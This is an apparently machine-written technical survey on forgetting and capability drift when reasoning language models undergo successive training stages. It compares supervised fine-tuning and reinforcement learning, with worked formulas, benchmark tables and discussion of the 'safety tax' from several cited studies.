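# Forgetting and capability drift as reasoning training data accumulates

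## Reasoning traces, two ways of training on them, and what forgetting means

When developers train a language model further, it can lose skills it already had, which researchers call forgetting. Forgetting matters especially for reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, because developers build them in several rounds of training, each with its own data and aim. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 examples of refusing harmful requests. Its average accuracy on three mathematics and science tests fell from 63.4% to 32.5%, below the 40.8% scored by the ordinary chat model it was built from.

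In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed that a small neural network that had learned one set of addition facts lost them while learning a second set. This effect became known as catastrophic forgetting. In 2017 James Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed a well-known remedy, elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks.

### Where reasoning traces come from

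A reasoning trace is the text a model writes between the question and its final answer. On a hard competition problem, it can run to thousands of words, including false starts and checks. Most reasoning models enclose the trace in a marked block so software can separate it from the answer.

Traces are also training data. People can write them, as they wrote most of the examples in early instruction-tuning sets, but stronger models more often generate them. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reports that large machine-written sets now work best on most tasks. Sheikh (2026), in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned*, describes two recipes, s1 and LIMO, that train on at most a thousand long traces from a stronger model, with five passes over the traces for s1 and fifteen for LIMO. Huang and colleagues' s1.1-32B comes from the s1 family.

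Developers can also train a model on its own traces. In rejection sampling, they sample several attempts at each problem and train on those that reach the right answer. The Chinese company DeepSeek built a set of about 800,000 samples this way for its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, roughly three-quarters of them reasoning problems. However, a right answer does not guarantee sound steps. When Alibaba's Qwen team collected traces from an earlier reasoning model, QwQ-32B, they discarded those with wrong answers, heavy repetition, clear guesswork, or a summary inconsistent with the reasoning.

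### Why the training comes in stages

A stage is one round of training with its own data and objective, and a checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights saved at one moment of training. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. This produces a pretrained base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In Lambert's example, a base model asked for the capital of France may continue with a list of similar questions. Instruction tuning trains the model to answer, and reasoning training usually follows, although some recipes apply reasoning training directly to the base model.

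The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) sets out one such pipeline in detail. The Qwen team first fine-tuned the pretrained base on a small, filtered set of long traces. They then rewarded correct answers on 3,995 problems with automatic checks, and over 170 training steps this raised the largest model's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) from 70.1 to 85.1. A further round of fine-tuning added a mode in which the model answers without thinking. Last came reinforcement learning on more than twenty kinds of general task. The team tested the 32-billion-parameter model, in its thinking mode, after each of the last three stages:

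| Test | After reasoning RL | After adding the non-thinking mode | After general RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 68.4 | 67.2 | 65.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 73.0 | 78.4 | 85.0 |
| Arena-Hard (general chat) | 86.8 | 89.4 | 93.8 |

The losses are small. AIME has thirty problems a year, so 2.4 points is less than one problem. But both reasoning scores fell at both later stages, even though the fine-tuning data for the non-thinking mode included fresh traces sampled from the reasoning model to preserve what it had learned. The Qwen team suspected that training on a broader range of tasks had weakened some of the model's specialised ability. They ran no experiment to isolate the cause, and they accepted the loss in exchange for a more versatile model.

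Developers also add training stages for other reasons, including safety. By 2026 several laboratories were training a separate specialist model for each domain, then using all the specialists to teach a single model. Lambert counts nine specialists behind Kimi K3 and more than ten behind Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. Training also continues after release, when companies and researchers adapt open reasoning models to their own tasks. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) point out in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* that this adaptation often uses ordinary pairs of instructions and responses, which contain no reasoning traces.

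Because there are so many training stages, "base model" no longer has one consistent meaning. Lambert uses it for a model that has had only pretraining. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) uses it for an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 with three billion parameters, and *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), a work on safety training, uses "base LRM" for a large reasoning model that has finished its reasoning training. This inconsistency can make comparisons misleading. Huang and colleagues treat the instruction-tuned Qwen-32B as the base of DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter model, while *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) classes DeepSeek's Qwen-based distilled models as trained from a pretrained base. If Harmon and colleagues are right, the difference between those two models does not measure the effect of a single stage.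 Here, "starting model" means the model just before the stage under discussion, whatever its earlier training, and "pretrained base model" means one that has had only pretraining.

### Two training objectives

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce given texts. Write x for the prompt, y for a response (trace and answer together), and π(y | x) for the probability that the model π assigns to that response. For one example the loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

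$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\log \pi(y \mid x), \qquad y \text{ fixed in advance.}$$

The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the word-pieces a model reads and writes, so its log probability is the sum of theirs. Developers usually leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum. The loss is large when the model assigns the target text a low probability, and training then raises that probability, even if the model would almost never have written the text itself.

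Reinforcement learning (RL) uses the same logarithm with different texts and a weight. In its basic form, the policy gradient, the loss for one sampled response is

$$L_{\text{RL}} = -A(x,y)\,\log \pi(y \mid x), \qquad y \text{ sampled from } \pi.$$

A(x, y) is the advantage, which measures how much better the response scored than a baseline for the same prompt. A positive advantage makes the response more probable, and a negative one makes it less so. If every advantage were 1, the formula would match the SFT loss except for where y comes from. Shenfeld and colleagues list two differences between the methods: RL trains on the model's own outputs, and it pushes probability away from bad outputs, which SFT never does.

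*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used way of computing the advantage. Older methods such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) train a second network to estimate a response's expected reward. GRPO instead samples a group of responses to one prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a model attempts a problem eight times and two attempts are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

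Text sampled from the current model is on-policy data ("policy" is the RL term for the model's output probabilities). Text fixed in advance is off-policy, whether people, another model or an older copy of the same model wrote it. SFT on a stored dataset is therefore off-policy, though a model's own recent solutions are far closer to on-policy than solutions from another source. RL is on-policy in principle but, as Lambert notes, usually a little off-policy in practice, because developers take several update steps on each batch of samples and the model has changed by the second step. The Qwen team deliberately used off-policy updates in their reasoning RL so that the model would learn more from each sample.

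### Measuring how far a model has moved

Every update shifts the model's output probabilities. The usual measure of the total shift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities and gives different values depending on their order.

Take a prompt with only two possible replies, A and B. The starting model gives each a probability of 0.5, and after a stage the trained model gives A 0.9 and B 0.1. Forward KL, written KL(starting model || trained model), averages the log-ratio of the two probabilities over the starting model's replies:

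$$0.5\,\ln\frac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5\,\ln\frac{0.5}{0.1} \approx 0.51.$$

Reverse KL, written KL(trained model || starting model), averages over the trained model's replies:

$$0.9\,\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1\,\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.37.$$

Both are zero when the two models agree exactly, and the gap between them grows as reply B becomes less likely. If training lowers B's probability to 0.01, forward KL rises to about 1.61 and reverse KL only to 0.64. As that probability approaches zero, forward KL grows without limit, while reverse KL never exceeds about 0.69 in this example. Forward KL is therefore the direction that is sensitive to replies the starting model gave and the trained model no longer gives.

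A real model has too many possible replies to list, so researchers sample replies from the model named first and average the difference in log-probability. The result depends on the prompts. Shenfeld and colleagues compute forward KL on prompts from the new task and report that it predicts how much a model forgets elsewhere. The KL penalty that many RL methods add to keep a model near its starting point normally uses reverse KL, so two papers that both use the phrase "KL from the base model" may be reporting different quantities about different models.

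### What counts as forgetting

Harmon and colleagues measure forgetting per question, as the share of test questions that a model answers correctly before a training stage and incorrectly after it. Backward transfer is the opposite change, from wrong to right, on material the stage did not train. An average score hides both. A model that answers 80 of 100 questions correctly before and after a stage may have kept the same 80, or it may have lost 15 and gained 15 others. Harmon and colleagues argue that gains do not cancel such losses, since remembering one American president does not make up for forgetting another.

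Some flips from right to wrong happen by chance. On questions with two options, a model that guesses at random before and after a training stage will appear to forget a quarter of them, so Harmon and colleagues subtract an estimate of these chance flips from their counts. They also caution that after a real flip, the model may still retain the answer even though the test no longer elicits it. "Forgetting" here therefore refers to a change in the model's test answers, whether or not the knowledge is gone.

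Capability drift is a broader term than forgetting and covers any change, up or down, in skills that a training stage did not aim to train. The drop in Qwen3-32B's mathematics scores after it gained a non-thinking mode counts as drift, but the rise in instruction-following after general RL does not, because that stage trained instruction-following.

Three different events go by the name of forgetting in work on reasoning models, and each needs its own comparison.

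Reasoning training can weaken skills the model had before that training. Huang and colleagues gave 1,000 harmful prompts to s1.1-32B and to the chat model it was trained from. They found that 16.7% of the chat model's answers were harmful, compared with 60.4% of s1.1-32B's. The model lost much of its earlier refusal behaviour even though the reasoning data had nothing to do with safety.

A later stage can also weaken reasoning that an earlier one built, as the refusal examples did to s1.1-32B. Huang and colleagues named this loss the safety tax. *SAVeR$^2$* defines it as reasoning performance after safety training minus performance before it, where a negative difference is a tax. Its size depends heavily on the data. The refusal examples that did the most damage had a short, fixed trace. When Huang and colleagues instead used 1,000 safety examples with long traces, average accuracy fell only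 to 56.3%, but the model still gave harmful answers to 30.8% of the test prompts, compared with 0.8% after the short refusals. The training method also seems to matter. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports that the tax can be avoided by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists further attempts, including freezing the parameters most important for reasoning.

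Measuring accuracy alone can miss this kind of damage. Twist and colleagues fine-tuned four open reasoning models on data without traces and found that the models soon stopped producing valid traces, while their final answers stayed plausible. In several settings, the responses that still contained a valid trace remained highly accurate even as they became much rarer.

Finally, a model can lose the ability to solve problems it learned to solve earlier in the same training run, even if the data and objective stay the same. Li and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Harmon and colleagues, call this temporal forgetting and report it under both SFT and GRPO. Detecting it requires testing intermediate checkpoints, because testing only before and after training can't distinguish a problem the model learned and then forgot from one it never learned.

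## What released reasoning models gained and lost, question by question

OpenThinker3-7B is an open reasoning model trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, on a large set of reasoning traces. Harmon and colleagues put the same general questions to both models. After correction for lucky guesses, their average scores were nearly the same, at 62.1% for the chat model and 62.8% for the reasoning model. But OpenThinker3 lost the right answer on 8.4% of the questions and gained it on 9.7%. These changes depended partly on the subject. The score on two tests about sports and films fell from 45.3% to 23.3%, while the score on a group of general-knowledge and reading tests rose from 52.5% to 66.6%. Anyone who relied on the older model for a particular kind of question could therefore be worse off, even though the average barely changed.

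### Counting the answers that change

The method needs a record of each answer before and after training. Write $a_i^{\text{pre}} = 1$ if the starting model answers question i correctly and 0 if it does not, and $a_i^{\text{post}}$ for the same result after training. Over N questions,

$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{a_i^{\text{pre}}=1,\ a_i^{\text{post}}=0\}, \qquad BT = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{a_i^{\text{pre}}=0,\ a_i^{\text{post}}=1\}.$$

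F measures forgetting, and BT measures the opposite change. BT includes gains that the training was meant to produce, such as better mathematics after training on mathematics, so it is broader than backward transfer in the strict sense, which covers only unplanned gains. BT minus F equals the change in average accuracy, so accuracy alone is not enough to calculate either number.

On multiple-choice tests some of these flips are luck. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows the answer or picks at random among the k options. A random pick fails with probability (k − 1)/k, so for every k − 1 wrong answers there should be about one lucky right one. If mean accuracy is $\bar a$, the lucky share of all questions is $(1-\bar a)/(k-1)$. A chance loss requires a lucky guess before training and a wrong answer after it, and a chance gain requires the reverse. Treating the two events as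 independent gives

$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-\bar a^{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,(1-\bar a^{\text{post}}), \qquad BT_{\text{chance}} = (1-\bar a^{\text{pre}})\,\frac{1-\bar a^{\text{post}}}{k-1}.$$

The corrected measures subtract these terms and stop at zero:

$$F_{\text{true}} = \max(F - F_{\text{chance}},\,0), \qquad BT_{\text{true}} = \max(BT - BT_{\text{chance}},\,0).$$

Suppose accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80% to 70%, with 14% of the questions going from right to wrong and 4% from wrong to right. The correction for chance subtracts 0.2 × 0.3 / 3 = 0.02 from each share, leaving 12% forgotten and 2% gained. The correction always subtracts the same amount from both shares, so the net change stays the same unless one of them reaches zero.

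The result is a share of all questions, so a weak model's losses look small because it had little to lose. Harmon and colleagues therefore also report a ceiling, the share of questions the starting model knew, not counting lucky guesses. In the example, the ceiling is (4 × 0.8 − 1)/3, or 73.3%. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) instead divides the lost answers by the initially correct answers, which gives 14/80, or 17.5%, before any correction for guessing. For OpenThinker3, a loss of 8.4% against a ceiling of 62.1% means about 13.5% of what the chat model knew was missing from the reasoning model's answers.

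The independence assumption is doubtful, because a question that was too hard before training often remains too hard afterwards. In the worked example, the starting model guesses on 26.7% of the questions. If the trained model still guessed on all of those, luck alone would turn 26.7% × 1/4 × 3/4 = 5% of the questions from right to wrong, and subtracting 2% would leave three percentage points of luck in the forgetting figure. Harmon and colleagues also ran every test with at least three random seeds and recounted using only the questions on which two runs agreed both before and after training. A model guessing among four options gives two right answers and then two wrong ones only 3.5% of the time, compared with 18.75% for one right answer and then one wrong. The stricter count correlated closely with the chance-adjusted one across the tests and showed the same overall trends, so comparisons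 between models are more reliable than the exact percentages.

### What each kind of reasoning training cost

Harmon and colleagues compared nearly 30 released models with the checkpoints they came from, mostly in the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. They used 12 general benchmarks, split into close to 100 subject tests, and six sets of free-form mathematics problems. Most models could write up to 32,768 tokens per question. They sorted the results into nine groups, adding a safety group when both models were instruction-tuned. They call forgetting low below 10%, moderate from 10% to 20%, and high above 20%.

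The table gives their figures for the main reasoning models as percentages of questions, corrected for guessing. Free-form mathematics has its own columns because the largest gains are there.

| Model | Lost, overall | Gained, overall | Lost, free-form maths | Gained, free-form maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **From a pretrained base model** | | | | |
| QwQ-32B | 5.4 | 10.3 | 1.1 | 54.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 6.0 | 10.0 | 1.3 | 50.3 |
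| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 8.7 | 14.3 | 0.8 | 50.5 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 9.3 | 15.4 | 0.6 | 49.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 21.4 | 6.7 | 2.1 | 23.6 |
| **Instruction-tuned, small trace set** | | | | |
| s1.1-7B | 7.7 | 9.1 | 5.7 | 14.3 |
| s1.1-14B | 5.3 | 7.2 | 2.8 | 20.5 |
| s1.1-32B | 3.9 | 6.2 | 1.4 | 32.2 |
| LIMO v1 (32B) | 2.6 | 6.2 | 1.1 | 32.6 |
| **Instruction-tuned, large training run** | | | | |
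| OpenThinker-7B | 12.6 | 7.7 | 4.6 | 18.9 |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 8.4 | 9.7 | 1.7 | 38.7 |
| OpenThinker2-32B | 2.9 | 5.3 | 1.5 | 37.5 |
| OpenCodeReasoner-7B | 17.7 | 6.7 | 11.4 | 15.8 |
| OpenCodeReasoner-14B | 14.9 | 5.8 | 7.7 | 22.0 |
| INTELLECT-2 (32B) | 1.3 | 1.4 | 4.0 | 6.1 |

Models trained to reason from a pretrained base lost about as much as models given ordinary instruction tuning. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which shares a pretrained base with QwQ-32B, lost 6.7% and gained 8.2%. In free-form mathematics it gained 18.6%, about a third of QwQ's gain. Harmon and colleagues attribute much of the gain in this part of the table to better instruction following, because a pretrained base model often fails to give an answer it could have given.

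Losses were low except in the group labeled culture, where the QwQ and R1-Distill models lost between 15.7% and 29.0%. That group contains only two tests, one on sports and one on film recommendations, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct lost 15.2% on it without any long-trace training. The result is therefore weak evidence that reasoning traces in particular cause models to lose cultural knowledge.

Models trained on small sets of reasoning traces had the smallest losses. The s1.1 and LIMO models were trained on at most a thousand traces, and the larger models lost less than the smaller ones. Nearly all of the large gains were in free-form mathematics. Harmon and colleagues infer that a few passes over so little data leave most of the earlier knowledge in place.

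That inference holds for the skills they tested. On their safety group, which consists of multiple-choice questions on topics such as moral disputes, law and common falsehoods, s1.1-32B lost only 4.5%. But Huang and colleagues found that the same model had become much less likely to refuse harmful requests. A model can still choose the right answers on a multiple-choice test after its refusals have weakened.

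Results vary widely after large training runs. The most informative comparison is between three models that started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, because their differences can't come from size or starting model. OpenThinker and OpenThinker3, which had broad training mixes, lost 12.6% and 8.4%. OpenCodeReasoner, trained on code, lost 17.7% and gained the least. It also lost 11.4% of the free-form mathematics questions, so its losses extended to a related technical skill. But a broad mix alone did not prevent losses. OpenThinker lost more than it gained, and it lost more than s1.1-7B, which was trained on a thousand traces.

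Harmon and colleagues conclude in their main text that no single factor, whether starting model, amount of data or scale, explains the large-data results. In an appendix, they regroup the models by one property at a time and conclude more firmly that the composition of the data matters most and that mixing domains reduces forgetting. This regrouping can mislead because it doesn't hold the other properties constant. For example, their case against narrow data draws on models like OpenMath2, a narrow mathematics model whose 28.8% loss is the largest in the study. They list OpenMath2 among the models trained from an instruction-tuned start, but its ceilings are identical to those of the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B. Its loss therefore appears to cover all training since the pretrained base model, so it is not directly comparable with OpenThinker's.

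The study also pools SFT and RL because the two appeared similar in forgetting and gains. But results vary so widely among the RL-trained models that this comparison could miss a considerable difference between the methods. INTELLECT-2 lost 1.3%, for example, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct lost 21.4%. The grouping is also uncertain, since Harmon and colleagues list OpenThinker3 under SFT in one place and describe it as the product of large-scale RL in another. Controlled experiments that hold the starting model and the new task fixed do find a difference between SFT and RL.

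INTELLECT-2 scored hardly better than its starting model even on the mathematics it was trained for, and Harmon and colleagues suspect that the training left it largely unchanged. If so, its figures show roughly how many answers flip because the models sample their responses at random: a little over 1% on the general tests and 4% to 6% in free-form mathematics, where the correction for guessing does not apply. Differences of a point or two in the mathematics columns therefore deserve little weight.

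### Right answers in the wrong form

A test records forgetting whenever the marking software fails to find the right answer, and specialised training often changes how a model writes its answers. Harmon and colleagues read individual responses and found several such cases. Some code-trained models assigned the correct answer to a variable and then printed the variable. When the options were numbers, OpenCodeReasoner gave the number beside the letter instead of the letter it was asked for. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, whose losses stand out in the table, sometimes drifted into unrelated text in several languages.

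The prompt can also make a model appear to have forgotten more than it has. Qwen2.5-Coder, which had extra pretraining on code, seemed to have forgotten a great deal when given a chat-style question with no examples, and it often surrounded its answer with code. Much of the apparent loss disappeared once the prompt included a few worked examples to show the expected format. Harmon and colleagues therefore used worked examples for every pretrained base model in the main comparisons.

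For the remaining cases, a second language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, extracted the answer from each response in place of fixed text patterns. This reduced the apparent losses of outliers such as Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct but left the overall trends unchanged. The extractor is given the correct answer, so it may count some wrong responses as correct. Even so, formatting is unlikely to explain the overall trends, since they held under both methods, though it does inflate the worst losses.

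Whether a formatting failure should count depends on what the reader wants to know. The model may still retain the fact, but software that needs a single letter can't use the response. *CapTrack* (2026), which measures forgetting after further training on legal and medical material, finds that such habits suffer more than knowledge does, with the largest changes in robustness and default behaviour. After GRPO on the legal data, medium-sized models showed little forgetting on average, but some became noticeably worse at following the required answer protocol. These experiments did not use reasoning traces, but they suggest that knowledge questions alone understate what further training changes.

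### Small models and long traces

The s1.1 results already show smaller models losing more, and two other studies find small models losing mathematics itself after training on mathematical traces. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *MetaGDPO*, fine-tuned three models of seven or eight billion parameters on LIMO's 817 problems. All three had already had reasoning training, and all three got worse on average over six mathematics tests:

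| Starting model | Mathematics average, before → after | AIME 2024, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 79.2 → 70.6 | 72.7 → 56.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 68.6 → 61.0 | 56.5 → 42.7 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 60.0 → 56.1 | 43.8 → 34.0 |

Qwen3-8B solved nearly five fewer of the thirty AIME problems, averaged over 16 attempts at each, which is too large a drop to attribute to sampling. Zhang and colleagues think it happened because LIMO's problems were chosen for difficulty, without regard to what the model being trained already knew, and the small models lost simple skills while learning hard ones. The distilled Llama model fell from 77.9% to 67.1% on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems.

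The same traces improve 32-billion-parameter models, but those models differ from Qwen3-8B in more than size. The 32B models that Harmon and colleagues tested started as ordinary chat models with much to gain from long traces, while Qwen3-8B already reasoned well in its own way.

Zhang and colleagues also trained on LIMO mixed with STAR-1, a set of 1,000 safety examples, which gives some evidence on the effect of broader data. With the mixture, Qwen3-8B averaged 77.1%, recovering most of the loss. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B averaged 60.6%, no better than with LIMO alone, because its GSM8K score fell from 89.7% to 46.5% and cancelled gains on other benchmarks. Their own method raised Qwen3-8B to 80.1%, slightly above its starting score, but it combines 5,000 questions from several domains with a different training objective, so the result cannot be credited to the data alone.

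In *Through the Valley*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) trained nine instruction-tuned models, ranging from half a billion to 14 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 220,000 mathematical traces written by DeepSeek-R1. Every trace reached the correct answer. They then averaged accuracy over three mathematics tests.

After training on 8,000 traces, accuracy dropped in every model family. Gemma-3-1B fell to about a quarter of its original score, and Qwen2.5-14B went from 50% to 45%. With more traces, larger models recovered faster. The 14B model was well above its starting score after 16,000 traces and reached 66% after 32,000. The 1.5B model had only just passed its starting score at 32,000. The smallest models never recovered. After all 220,000 traces, Qwen2.5-0.5B had dropped from 14% to 11% and Gemma-3-1B from 24% to 15%.

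Luo and colleagues' explanation for the dip is that a model learns the style of a long trace before the rest of it. After training on 8,000 traces, the share of responses in which Qwen models stopped to reconsider their work rose from under 5% to about 75%, and in the 1.5B and 3B models these responses ran about 2,000 tokens longer than the others. Longer working gives a weak model more steps where it can make mistakes. To test this separately from mathematical knowledge, the researchers gave models simple arithmetic expressions with 5 to 15 operations. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell by 30% after training on 8,000 traces, while its average response grew from about 600 to 3,600 tokens. In the responses the researchers read, a model trained on 8,000 traces often repeated "wait", restated equations and kept making similar mistakes, while one trained on 64,000 checked its steps more effectively.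 These results fit the explanation, but response length and training changed together, so the experiment cannot show that length caused the errors.

The 14B results are hard to reconcile with those for s1.1-14B, which trained on only 1,000 traces and gained far more free-form mathematics than it lost. The s1 problems were carefully selected, and training made five passes over them. The tests also differed, as Luo and colleagues cut responses off at 16,384 tokens, half the limit that Harmon and colleagues allowed. With a tighter limit, more traces are left unfinished and marked wrong. The number of traces alone does not predict whether a small set will help or harm.

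### Finding an answer in a long input

Training on long traces might also be expected to weaken a model's use of long inputs, since the training problems are usually short. Wang, Li and Zeng (2025), in *Beyond Isolated Capabilities*, tested this on four of DeepSeek's distilled models and found the opposite. They gave each model a factual question with 10 to 80 documents, only one of which held the answer, and moved that document through ten positions in the input. They also asked the questions with no documents at all, so that the model had to answer from memory. The scores are percentages of answers that match the reference exactly:

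| Starting model | From memory, before → after distillation | With documents, before → after distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.2 → 22.6 | 51.2 → 55.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 38.2 → 30.7 | 57.1 → 64.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 40.2 → 40.7 | 63.9 → 68.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 67.4 → 56.1 | 77.0 → 79.8 |

All four models became better at using documents, and for the Qwen models the gain was largest with the longest inputs. With 80 documents, Qwen2.5-14B rose from 48.2% to 61.4%. The distilled models could write up to 4,096 tokens before answering, while the starting models in the table answered directly. Extra writing alone does not explain the gain, because asking the starting models to reason step by step lowered the average for three of the four. The distilled models went through the documents one by one and compared them with the question.

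Recall from memory declined by 7.5 to 11.3 points in three of the four models. Incorrectly formatted answers are an unlikely cause, since scores rose under the same exact-match scoring when documents were present, although the documents do supply the wording. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which appears in both studies, gained more than it lost on the mostly multiple-choice tests of Harmon and colleagues but lost more than a quarter of its score here. Testing whether a model can recall a fact unaided may reveal losses that are missed when it only has to recognise the fact among four options.

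Prompt format also matters in long-input tests. RULER, a common test of retrieval from long texts, ends its prompt with the beginning of the answer sentence for the model to complete, but reasoning models tend to start reasoning instead. *LoongRL* (2025), a paper on training models to reason over long inputs, therefore removed that ending for reasoning models and allowed them 8,192 tokens. With the original prompt, a model could have scored lower because it reasoned before answering, even if it could still retrieve the information.

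Hybrid models do lose long-range retrieval, as *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows. These models save computation by replacing most of their attention layers with a mechanism that compresses earlier text. They rely mostly on the few remaining full attention layers to find details far back in the input. After fine-tuning on mathematical traces, HypeNet-9B's success rate at finding a fact hidden in 256,000 tokens of text fell from 67.2% to 9.4% on one version of the test.

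Zhou and colleagues trace the loss to the weights that decide where an attention layer looks. Each step of a worked solution depends mostly on the steps just before it. If the trace behaves like a chain in which each state depends only on the last, they prove that the average training signal between two tokens at distance τ is at most

$$C\,e^{-\tau/W},$$

where C and W are constants. Training then adjusts the "where to look" weights almost entirely for nearby text. Measurements on HypeNet-2B fit an exponential decay. The signal decays in pretraining as well, however, so decay alone does not explain why traces do harm that pretraining did not. Better evidence comes from putting the old weights back. Restoring only the "where to look" weights in the full attention layers raised HypeNet-5B from 65.4% to 76.4% on a harder version of the test and kept its reasoning performance strong, which a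 mere change in answer format would not explain. The Qwen2.5 and Llama models that Wang and colleagues tested have full attention in every layer, and that may be why their retrieval survived.

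## Adding one reasoning dataset after another

The comparisons so far mostly measure a model before and after one block of training. A developer who adds science data one month and code data the next also needs to know how each new stage affects the skills learned in earlier stages, which requires testing every skill after every stage.

### Four datasets in turn

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation as a Performance Recovery Mechanism for LLMs*, ran this kind of test on the nine-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-9B. They updated all its weights on four datasets in turn: science questions, requests that call for a software tool, GSM8K word problems and programming tasks. Each dataset had 2,674 to 4,046 examples. The table gives accuracy in percent after each stage, and bold marks the skill just trained.

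| Latest stage | Science | Tool use | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | **72.6** | 46.4 | 65.3 | 67.3 |
| Tool use | 61.3 | **69.1** | 62.0 | 9.3 |
| Mathematics | 62.3 | 61.9 | **55.3** | 61.3 |
| Code | 59.8 | 67.0 | 51.3 | **58.0** |

The science score fell by 12.8 points overall. It fell by 11.3 during the tool-use stage, then rose by 1.0 during mathematics and fell by 2.5 during code. The rise amounts to five of the 507 test questions in a single run of the sequence, though Liu and colleagues describe it as a partial recovery. In a separate experiment, they trained the same model on science and then tool use three times, changing only the random seed. The tool-use stage lowered the science score by 0.8, 5.9 and 7.5 points. Given that spread, a one-point rise is weak evidence that mathematics training helped science.

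The code score changed the most in the table. It dropped from 67.3% to 9.3% after tool-use training and returned to 61.3% after mathematics training, before the model had seen any of the code data. Liu and colleagues examined the drop and found that the model had stopped writing code in the required format. They did not investigate why the score recovered after mathematics training.

The mathematics and code stages also lowered the scores they were meant to raise. The paper lists 500 test questions for each skill, but all the scores in those two columns are multiples of 1/150, so the tests were probably smaller than stated. If the mathematics test had 150 questions, the model answered ten fewer correctly after the mathematics stage than before it. Liu and colleagues do not say whether the training targets contained reasoning traces. The solutions supplied with GSM8K are a few lines long,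 so the study is better evidence about successive fine-tuning in general than about long traces.

In the three-seed experiment, which trained a small set of added weights, the tool-use stage that followed science training caused general benchmark scores to drift in both directions. GSM8K fell from 88.6% to 84.2%, and TruthfulQA, a test of common falsehoods, fell from 62.0% to 56.3%. HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene, rose from 70.5% to 73.3%.

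Order also seems to matter. When Liu and colleagues trained on tool use first, then science, code and mathematics, the tool-use score fell only from 71.1% to 70.1%, a difference of one question out of 97. The mathematics score, however, fell from 70.7% to 52.0% during the code stage.

Liu and colleagues then tried to restore science performance in the final model of the first sequence. In their version of self-distillation, the model samples its own answers, and training pulls its probabilities towards those of the checkpoint saved after the science stage. Science rose from 59.8% to 75.1%, above its original 72.6%, and the other three skills improved slightly. But fine-tuning on the science data again reached 71.8%, and replaying all four datasets reached 72.8%. In the three-seed experiment, self-distillation and fine-tuning again on science reached similar scores, 62.5% and 62.9%, while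 replay reached 66.2%.

Self-distillation had a clearer advantage after the reversed sequence. There, fine-tuning again on tool use lowered the tool-use score from 70.1% to 56.7% and the code score to zero, while self-distillation left both almost unchanged. These results come from single runs in a draft paper, and one of its headings has a note to confirm the set-up.

### Training in stages compared with mixing the data

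Training on datasets in sequence can harm a model because the data are poor or because of the sequence itself. In *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) separated these causes by training models on the same four domains (mathematics, science, logic puzzles and code) both one at a time and all together. They started from DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, which already write reasoning traces. The table shows the 7B model's accuracy in percent.

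| Test | Starting model | SFT, mixed | SFT, in stages | RL, mixed | RL, in stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 91.8 | 94.6 | 81.4 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 49.2 | 53.1 | 38.6 | 56.5 | 58.2 |
| MMLU (science) | 51.8 | 61.7 | 35.3 | 62.2 | 65.9 |
| GPQA (science) | 48.5 | 52.5 | 39.1 | 52.8 | 55.6 |
| Knights and Knaves (logic) | 62.0 | 66.0 | 46.0 | 67.0 | 66.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 36.5 | 40.0 | 29.5 | 39.9 | 44.2 |

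Mixed SFT raised all six scores, by an average of 4.7 points, while SFT in stages lowered all six, by an average of 11.7, so doing SFT in sequence was itself harmful. RL in stages, using GRPO, raised the average by 7.5 points.

Every score fell under staged SFT, including those for the domain trained last. Earlier stages must have left damage that the last stage could not repair, or made its data less effective. There were no later data to overwrite what the model learned in that domain, and the datasets were not all bad, since SFT on each domain alone improved that domain's scores.

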